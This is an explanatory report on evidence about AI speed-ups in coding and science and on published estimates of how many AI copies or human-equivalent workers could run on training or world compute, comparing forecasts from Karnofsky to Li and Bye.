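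Claims of much larger speed-ups tend to rest on weaker comparisons. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, discusses a claim, based on early users' estimates, that the AI research system Kosmos does six months' work in a day. The survey in *Kosmos* (2025) asked laboratories how much calendar time they would normally need to produce findings like those in the system's reports. Calendar time includes days when nobody is working on the problem, so the survey also asked how many full-time employees the project would need. Even with both answers, the comparison is only as accurate as the researchers' guesses about how long a discovery would have taken, which they make after seeing it.

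Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the company's Co-Scientist system took two days to reach a hypothesis that a laboratory had worked on for most of a decade. But proposing a hypothesis is only one part of a laboratory's work, so the ratio of the two times greatly overstates how much faster the whole project could have gone.

Controlled trials with programmers show much smaller effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI tools made programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. In another study, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. These trials measured people using AI tools, often early ones, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a current model can finish a task by itself.

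### What stays slow

An agent that runs a test suite has to wait for the results, however fast it generates tokens. It may also have to wait for agents it has delegated work to. A streaming rate in tokens per second leaves out these waits. When SemiAnalysis replays coding sessions, it keeps the recorded pauses between turns and shortens them only when the whole system would otherwise sit idle for more than 10 seconds.

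Human review can be a more serious delay. He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026.

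The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues could not rule out that the AI-written changes were more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

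The company eased the bottleneck mostly by relying less on people. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not capture defects that take a long time to appear. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on tool spending and many new codebases. In codebases from before 2022, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant.

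Scientists face a similar problem, and experiments delay them further. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists mostly put the saved time back into research.

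Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. According to Codreanu's figures, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request called for more scientific expertise.

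When AI speeds up idea generation and analysis, more work reaches the stages it has not sped up. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users, and the survey measured their impressions rather than their output.

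The delay depends heavily on the field. Software can check a formal proof, and teams of AI agents have finished large proofs in days. But researchers have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function. Automated laboratories could speed up some of this work. However, the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

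## Why one training run pays for many copies

Once training ends, the chips that trained a model can run copies of it. Each extra copy needs only enough computing power to generate its tokens. Two rules of thumb about arithmetic give a first estimate of how many copies the chips can run.

### From training tokens to copies

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to process one token in a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error and takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Researchers still count this way, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)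 uses the same multiples, with N standing for active parameters.

Suppose training takes t seconds. The cluster then performs 6ND ÷ t operations per second, and since each generated token costs 2N, it can generate:

tokens per second = (6ND ÷ t) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ t

The model's size cancels out. A larger model makes each token more expensive, but it also needed a proportionally larger cluster to finish training in the same time. If each copy writes r tokens per second:

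copies = 3D ÷ (t × r)

If a model trains on 30 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 33 trillion that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can generate three times as many tokens in the same period. That is 90 trillion tokens, or 10.4 million per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, slightly faster than human verbal thought, this is enough to run about one million copies. The number is so large because the model processes 30 trillion tokens in training, while one copy writes only 86 million in 100 days.

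This assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when they generate text as when they train. In practice they do less, because generation, unlike training, has to wait for memory. *SortedRL* (2026) notes this about the text that models generate during their own training. If generation uses the chips a quarter as efficiently, they can run about 260,000 copies instead of a million. The true fraction depends on how fast each copy has to run. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second, compared with a peak of 15,868 per chip across all the set-ups tested.

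The formula also leaves out the tokens that copies read. On the customer-service tasks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ordinary agents read about 46,000 to 77,000 tokens per task and wrote about 2,300 to 4,000, very roughly 20 read for each one written. But much of an agent's input is already cached, about 80% for another model in the same work. At that rate, an agent reads about four new tokens for each one it writes. Reading a token takes the same 2N of computation as writing one, but runs at close to training efficiency. At a quarter of that efficiency, writing one token takes as much hardware time as reading four, so including reading halves the number of copies again, to about 130,000.

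### Ten times the copies for a hundred times the computing

For a training run of fixed length, the number of copies grows only as fast as the amount of training data, D. How fast D grows depends on how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best division, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Since training takes 6ND operations, each should then grow with the square root of training compute. A run with a hundred times the compute would use ten times the data and yield ten times as many copies, each needing ten times the compute to run.

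Hoffmann and colleagues used three estimation methods, which give slightly different growth rates for data and therefore a 10- to 12-fold increase in copies. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that data should grow much more slowly, which would give only about 3.5 times as many copies. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every amount of data, which made the results of short runs look worse than necessary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found roughly equal growth in model size and data, although one found that the best ratio depends on data quality.

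Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing power. By the formula, a cluster that could train either model in a given time could also run more than four times as many copies of Chinchilla as of Gopher, so training a smaller model on more data improved quality and allowed more copies here.

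The number of copies grows only if the extra computing power comes from more chips rather than longer training. If a developer trains for twice as long on the same cluster, D rises by 41% but t doubles, so the same chips, now running a larger model, can run 29% fewer copies.

The researcher Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to OpenAI's models in the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), a podcast interview. Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, and that the number would rise tenfold with each generation. The first figure assumes a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days. At 20 tokens per parameter, this implies a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Each later generation has ten times as many of both:

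| Model | Parameters (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 10 | 300,000 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 100 | 3 million |
| GPT-6 | 50 | 1,000 | 30 million |

OpenAI does not publish these quantities, but the hundredfold jumps in training compute did not happen on schedule. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had found it could improve a model more cheaply through better post-training. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, a third of the number GPT-5 would need according to the table. The formula gives about a million copies for 33 trillion tokens, so Davidson's 3 million looks somewhat too high for a model trained on that much data.

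### Training on more data than the optimum

Most developers now train on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) puts the excess at about ten times for models such as Llama 3. If k is the number of training tokens per parameter and C is the training compute, then C = 6ND = 6D² ÷ k, which gives:

D = √(k × C ÷ 6)

A tenfold rise in k therefore gives about 3.2 times as many copies for the same training compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its k is about 670. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of 284 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. A 100-day cluster could run about 200,000 copies of that model, compared with about 1.1 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is rough because the rule of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

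By definition, a model trained at the optimal ratio is the best that its training compute could produce. A developer who moves away from that ratio so that each copy takes less computing power to run can run more copies, but each will be less capable. If developers instead run short of data, D is fixed, so all further computing power goes into a larger model and the number of copies stops growing. Repeating the same data would raise the number of copies again, since D counts every pass over a token, but the repeated passes probably teach the model less.

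### Long contexts and sparse models

The 2N rule leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the context. In Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention takes as much computation as everything else once the context is 12 times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For a width of 8,192, this happens at about 98,000 tokens, a normal context length for agents.

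Memory can reduce the number of copies much more. At 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2 reads 36 gigabytes of cache for each token it generates. A chip with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth could therefore generate at most 222 tokens per second across all its copies, while the arithmetic units of each chip in the earlier example could generate about 4,600. Contexts this long would cut the million copies to about 50,000.

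Newer designs remove most of this penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens of context, the model's cache is about 2% the size of a common older layout's and a tenth the size of the company's previous model's. If Mistral's 36-gigabyte cache shrank to 2% of its size, memory could support about 11,000 tokens per second per chip, and arithmetic would again be the limit.

The cancellation still holds for sparse models, as long as N means active parameters in both rules. Sparse models need more copies running together before the chips work efficiently, because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about one parameter in 33 for each token. If a model without experts needs about 300 streams to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, one this sparse needs about 10,000 spread over a group of chips. A small operator may never have that many users at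 once, but a cluster running hundreds of thousands of copies easily exceeds that number.

The chips must also send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this communication takes less time than the arithmetic in each layer, so a system that does both at once can hide the delay. Doing so made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as in strong systems that did the two separately.

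### When training is itself inference

Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, departs from the formula in a different way. The model attempts a task several times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and developers run it with the same software they use to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which writing attempts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step's time. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%.

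During this stage, the cluster is already running copies. If they take 80% of its time, ending training frees only the other 20%, and output rises by a factor of 1.25. The real gain is probably larger because reinforcement learning leaves some chips idle part of the time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), one model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and held up the rest. A public service could use the idle chips to serve other users.

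In reinforcement learning, each token of an attempt takes 2N operations to write and, if the model learns from it, another 6N. G such tokens therefore add 4G to the 3D in the formula, and N still cancels. Someone who knows only the total training compute, and assumes it all went on pre-training, will overestimate the model's size and so underestimate the number of copies. If half of it went on reinforcement learning, the true number is about 1.4 times the estimate. The share can be much higher than half for a small model built on an existing one. The main reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for its other training stages combined, though this leaves out the original pre-training of the models it started from.

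Reinforcement learning also tends to produce models that reason at length. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if better performance depends on more computing at inference, each copy costs more to run and fewer can run at once. If a model needs ten times as many tokens per task, each copy must write 100 tokens per second instead of 10 to finish as much work as before, and the hardware that ran a million copies would run only 100,000.

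### Increasing returns to computing power

A company may never use its whole training cluster to run copies, because it wants to train the next model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use roughly 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. With that split, a company would have twice as many chips for serving as for training, so it could run twice as many copies as the formula gives while still training the next model. Copies that do AI research would be harder to fit in, because they would compete for chips with the experiments they were meant to design.

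Epoch AI argues that the ability to train once and deploy many times gives AI increasing returns to scale: doubling the computing power more than doubles the output. The argument has two premises. With a given model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output. And developers can trade training compute against inference compute while output stays the same. They can, for example, train a smaller model for longer so that it is cheaper to run, or save on training and let the model make repeated attempts. If x times the training compute allows x^c times less inference compute, the premises together imply:

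output ∝ I × T^c

T is training compute and I is inference compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on training and the same on inference. Doubling only the inference compute doubles the output, and with c = 1, so does doubling only the training compute. Doubling both gives four times the output with twice the total compute. Even with c = 0.5, doubling both would raise the output 2.8-fold.

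Human economies can get increasing returns too, because more people and capital lead to more research, which improves technology and makes everyone more productive. AI would have this advantage, but a developer can also copy an improved AI worker, which no employer can do with a person.

Output rises fourfold only if each copy also becomes more productive. If the developer divides the extra training compute equally between model size and data, doubling all the computing power gives only 1.4 times as many copies, so each must get 2.8 times as much done, whether by working faster, needing fewer attempts or doing better work. If the developer keeps the model the same size and doubles the data, the number of copies doubles, but each still has to be twice as productive. The case for increasing returns therefore depends mostly on how much training improves each copy. The first premise is also generous,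 since it assumes that twice as many copies always find twice as much useful work.

Epoch AI adds that the trade between training and inference typically holds over only a few factors of ten. Returns can still increase within this limit, because a developer who expands both together never needs to trade very far. But they can't increase forever, since even a perfectly trained model needs some minimum of computation to produce a token. Epoch AI expects increasing returns to last for some number of doublings, until further training no longer helps with the task.

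Epoch AI models an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them for training and inference. Each time the chip stock doubles, accumulated training compute also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. If c = 1, the growth rate doubles each time, so growth is faster than exponential. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. Epoch AI calls both assumptions unrealistic.

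## Estimates of how many human-equivalent copies could run

Most of the well-known estimates of how many AI workers could run at once fall between about 100,000 and 2 billion. Much of this spread arises because the estimates cover different chips in different years, and because some count copies while others count human-equivalents. Each estimate divides a total amount of computing power, tokens or memory by the amount one worker needs.

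### Reusing the chips that trained the model

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy considered what the builder of the first human-level AI could do with the computing power that trained it. Karnofsky's answer was to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. It is easy to find inputs that give a number of this size. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, then:

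10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years of work by one copy

This figure is a total amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. Chips that did the training in 100 days could also do the 320 million years of work in 100 days, but only by running more than a billion copies at once. A training run of 10³⁰ operations is also more than 30,000 times as large as GPT-4's, by Davidson's estimate, so the result does not describe current systems.

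The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt chose a nearer date in *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?* (2023). Steinhardt forecast that a leading model of 2030 would work about five times as fast as a person, and that its developer could run at least a million copies, with 1.8 million as a central figure. A copy can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while an employee works about 2,000, so each copy has 4.4 times an employee's hours:

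1.8 million × 5 × 4.4 ≈ 40 million human-equivalents

Steinhardt's 1.8 million copies are far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, but each is worth 22 employees because it works faster and for longer hours. Together they equal about 40 million employees, almost as many people as work in Germany.

Estimates like these usually assume that a company runs its AI only on the chips it used for training. That probably gives too low a count for a system that could do any remote job. Its owner could earn more per rented chip than any other cloud customer, so it could keep outbidding them and spending the proceeds on more chips. If two companies had such systems, the chips would run AI workers whichever company won the bidding. A leak or theft could also spread the model to chips around the world. On this view, estimates should count all the world's AI chips.

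The main reply is that this would take time. Cloud companies have promised many of their chips to other customers under long contracts, and buyers need time to decide what to do with AI workers. A government worried about theft might also forbid the company from running its model on anyone else's hardware. It may therefore be right to count only one company's chips for the first months, and the world's chips after that.

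The estimated number of copies changes by roughly a factor of ten depending on whether it is based on one company's computing power or the world's. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

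### From tokens to human-equivalents

In October 2025 Epoch AI took a different approach, starting from the number of tokens a company generates in a day. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips that generate text reach only part of their peak speed, assumed here to be 5% to 30%, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations, so OpenAI's chips could generate very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

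Usage figures give a similar total. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and adding another 4 trillion for developers who use OpenAI's API brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion. As a check, it cites a report that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, though that count probably includes text the models read as well as text they wrote.

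The next, much harder step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. One estimate is 240,000 tokens, the amount of verbal thought in a person's working day. Another comes from software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens over an eight-hour day.

| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per human working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
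|---|---|---|
| Human verbal thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined these estimates into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the estimate from software tasks alone. The estimate based on verbal thought is much higher because it assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thinking, which is clearly wrong for programming. For translation, where GPT-5 needs fewer tokens than a person, even 80 million would be too low.

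This method needs no separate assumption about speed or hours, because a copy that runs faster or works through the night adds more tokens to the daily total. But OpenAI was already using those tokens to answer its customers, so it could have deployed the 7 million workers only by diverting chips from serving those customers.

Seven million workers would be more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000. They would still be well under 1% of the world's working population. An hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in a programmer's pay would cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens.

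### Why a comparison with the brain gives a smaller number

Instead of counting tokens, some researchers divide the available computing power by the amount a human brain uses. The usual figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that this would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, enough for about 100,000 brains. That is about 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million, though Epoch AI gives the difference as around 500 times. The difference falls to about 20 times if each simulated brain works around the clock and so counts as three employees.

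The rest of the gap exists because a language model needs little computing per token. At the median figures, GPT-5 uses about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A copy that writes at the speed of verbal thought therefore uses about 4.4 × 10¹² operations per second, less than a two-hundredth of the brain figure. GPT-5 needs more tokens than a person, but this cancels only part of the advantage.

The brain figure is a poor guide to how much computing a debugging session needs, since a brain also sees, moves a body and learns while it thinks. It may be more useful for a future system that can do everything a person can, if that system needs far more computing per token than GPT-5. Even then the figure is very uncertain. Some researchers prefer 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would make every count based on the brain ten times as large.

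### Counting memory

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a 2022 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz objected to the common assumption that people could clone an AI system as often as they liked. He argued that making many copies would be difficult because the models of the time needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, and later models would need more.

The post also estimated what a simulated worker would cost. Speaking at a normal rate takes about 10,000 passes through the model per hour. Unspoken thought, and repeated attempts to make the result reliable, would raise this to between 100,000 and 1 million. GPT-5 later needed about that many tokens for an hour's work on software. The post's cost estimate of $100 to $1,000 per hour, for a model with 10 trillion parameters, was much too high. GPT-5 appears to use 33 to 200 times fewer parameters per token, which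 roughly explains why it costs about a hundredth as much.

An extra copy can use the parameters already on the chips, but it needs space for its own cache, so the chips' memory still limits how many copies they can run.

A more recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It uses projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, could be made, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the result as about 30 million to 170 million concurrent agents on frontier models, with 30 million to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

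Benchmark results help explain the large gap between models. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives a figure of 57.5 concurrent DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300 chip. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and each of those chips could run only one or two Claude Fable 5 agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro's small cache probably explains part of the difference.

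Boaz's objection still holds on hardware like the older H200 chip, which runs only 1.4 agents in the same benchmark. A typical H200 server has eight chips and about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 0.8 terabytes of that even at 4 bits each.

Li and Bye convert agents into full-time workers by comparing hours. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. The frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

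Comparing hours assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does, which can be checked by counting tokens. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark sets two speeds for each agent, 20 and 60 tokens per second. At 20, an agent writes about 12 million tokens in a week. GPT-5 uses between 4 million and 40 million tokens to do the software work a person does in a 40-hour week, so the agent would be worth between 0.3 and 3 people, not 4.2. At 60 tokens per second, it would be worth between 0.9 and 9. The figure of 4.2 is therefore reasonable for fast agents and probably too high for slow ones.

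The number of human-equivalent copies also depends on the task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital employees, but that they would write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. With ordinary desktop software, they would be no faster than people and might be slower. On a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, but research on a related test found that agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

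The memory estimate is the number of copies the hardware could support, and fewer may actually run. Delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle. Demand is a larger uncertainty. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Many of the agents will therefore have no work unless customers start buying much faster than before or prices fall.

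### Scenarios for 2027 and after

Other well-known estimates come from scenarios that forecast several things besides hardware. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the developers of the first human-level general AI would soon run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, then speed them up by a factor of ten or more. He assumes that the cost per token of the best models stays about the same from one generation to the next, because GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, despite being much better.

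The assumption makes an enormous difference over several generations. Epoch AI has put the largest training run possible by 2030 at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 6,700 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Suppose it lasts 115 days, as Davidson assumed for GPT-4, whose training chips could run 300,000 copies:

| What one copy costs to run in 2030 | Copies on the training chips |
|---|---|
| The same as a copy of GPT-4 | 2 billion |
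| 82 times as much, because half of the growth in training goes into model size | 25 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, like a brain | 20 million |

The guess that cost per token would stay constant has been more accurate so far. GPT-5 probably has fewer active parameters than the 500 billion Davidson assumed for GPT-4. But Aschenbrenner also counted 100 tokens per minute as one person's thinking, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 needed at least 17 times as many to do a day's software work. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, OpenAI was already generating enough tokens each day in 2025 to equal a day's work by almost 400 million people.

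In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In this scenario, the chips used to train a model would run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, given the cluster sizes Amodei expected by about 2027. A million copies running without a break would amount to 42 million human-equivalents at the lower speed and 420 million at the higher. Leading models in 2026 write at 6 to 30 times the speed of verbal thought, which reaches only the lower part of the 10-to-100-fold range.

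Dean produced the most detailed calculation of this kind for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a leading company uses only 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. Dean expects the company not to run more because it would by then have plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. The detailed table behind the forecast gives lower numbers for the same months, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Together these would write about 40% as much text as the million copies in the forecast's summary.

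The calculation assumes a hypothetical specialised chip that Dean expected AI companies to have by 2027. The chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and read 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip must read about 16 terabytes to produce one token for every copy, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies.

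The company could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth of its previous level.

Dean reaches the final figures by adding more chips and by assuming that the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its abilities rise from those of a median human researcher to far beyond any person's. The hardware forecast doesn't support this assumption, which is about progress in AI research. Dean describes the split of the company's computing power, including the 6%, as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

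### Where the differences come from

| Estimate | Date | Method | Hardware counted | Assumed speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | Training compute | Computing used in one training run | Human | Several hundred million copies for a year each |
| Steinhardt | 2023 | Training compute | One developer's chips in 2030 | 5 times human | 1.8 million copies |
| Davidson | 2023 | Training compute | GPT-4's training chips | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 copies |
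| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Constant cost per token | Chips for running models when AI first matches people | 100 tokens per minute per person | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Training compute | One training cluster, about 2027 | 10 to 100 times human | Millions of copies |
| Dean | April 2025 | Memory bandwidth | 6% of one company's computing power, late 2027 | 50 times human | 1 million copies |
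| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Tokens per day | OpenAI's chips for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million human-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, brain comparison | October 2025 | Brain compute | OpenAI's chips for running models | 10¹⁵ operations per second | About 100,000 brains |
| Li and Bye | October 2026 | Memory capacity | World shipments, 2025 to 2027 | Human (hours only) | 30 million to 170 million copies, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro |

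Much of the spread comes from how much hardware each estimate counts. If 1.9 billion agents need 33 million GB300 chips, and each chip is worth at least 2.5 H100s (Dean's figure for a slightly older chip), then Li and Bye count the equivalent of about 80 million H100s. The token estimate counts 480,000, about 170 times fewer. Scaling its 7 million workers up by 170 gives 1.2 billion, not very far from the 140 million to 700 million that the memory method gives for frontier models. An estimate's date matters for the same reason, because the total changes severalfold in even a single year, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

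The estimate depends just as much on the conversion from tokens to people, which remains uncertain however many chips are added. Aschenbrenner's 48,000 tokens per working day and the 8 million at the top of GPT-5's range also differ by a factor of about 170. Narrowing that range would require measuring how many tokens current models use in many kinds of work, compared with people doing the same work to the same standard. The software tasks are a start, but they cover only one occupation.

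On identical chips, the estimated number of copies differs by a factor of about 30 to 60 between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 1.9 billion figure is for agents running on the weaker model, which can do fewer tasks to a given standard.

All of these counts apply only to tasks the AI can do. GPT-5's range of tokens per hour comes from tasks it can complete, and if a model always fails at a task, no number of tokens equals an hour of a person's work on it. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Dean assume a future system that can do nearly everything, so their figures depend on whether that forecast of ability is correct.

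The number of human-equivalents that could run can therefore exceed the work available for them. Suppose a million people share an occupation, and AI can do only 70% of the job. If the people do only the other 30%, they can keep up with 3.3 times as much work as before, and the AI's share of that work is 2.3 million human-equivalents. With 7 million available, 4.7 million would have no work in that occupation, and doubling the number of chips would not increase its output.

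## How fast the capacity to run copies is growing

The number of copies that could run rises when companies install more chips, when the chips get better at running models, and when a given level of ability needs less hardware. Published growth rates vary from 2.5 to 13 times a year, mostly because they measure different parts of this growth.

### Chips installed and chips sold

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of it, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of each kind of chip from financial reports and company disclosures, then converts them to H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100.

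Sales have recently grown more slowly than that. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two rates differ mainly because they cover different years. As Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the 3.3 also comes from a trend in quarterly sales, but one that starts in 2022 and so includes a surge in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 74,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022, 343,000 in the same quarter of 2023 and 832,000 in that of 2024, so sales grew more than fourfold in the first year and 2.4-fold in the second.

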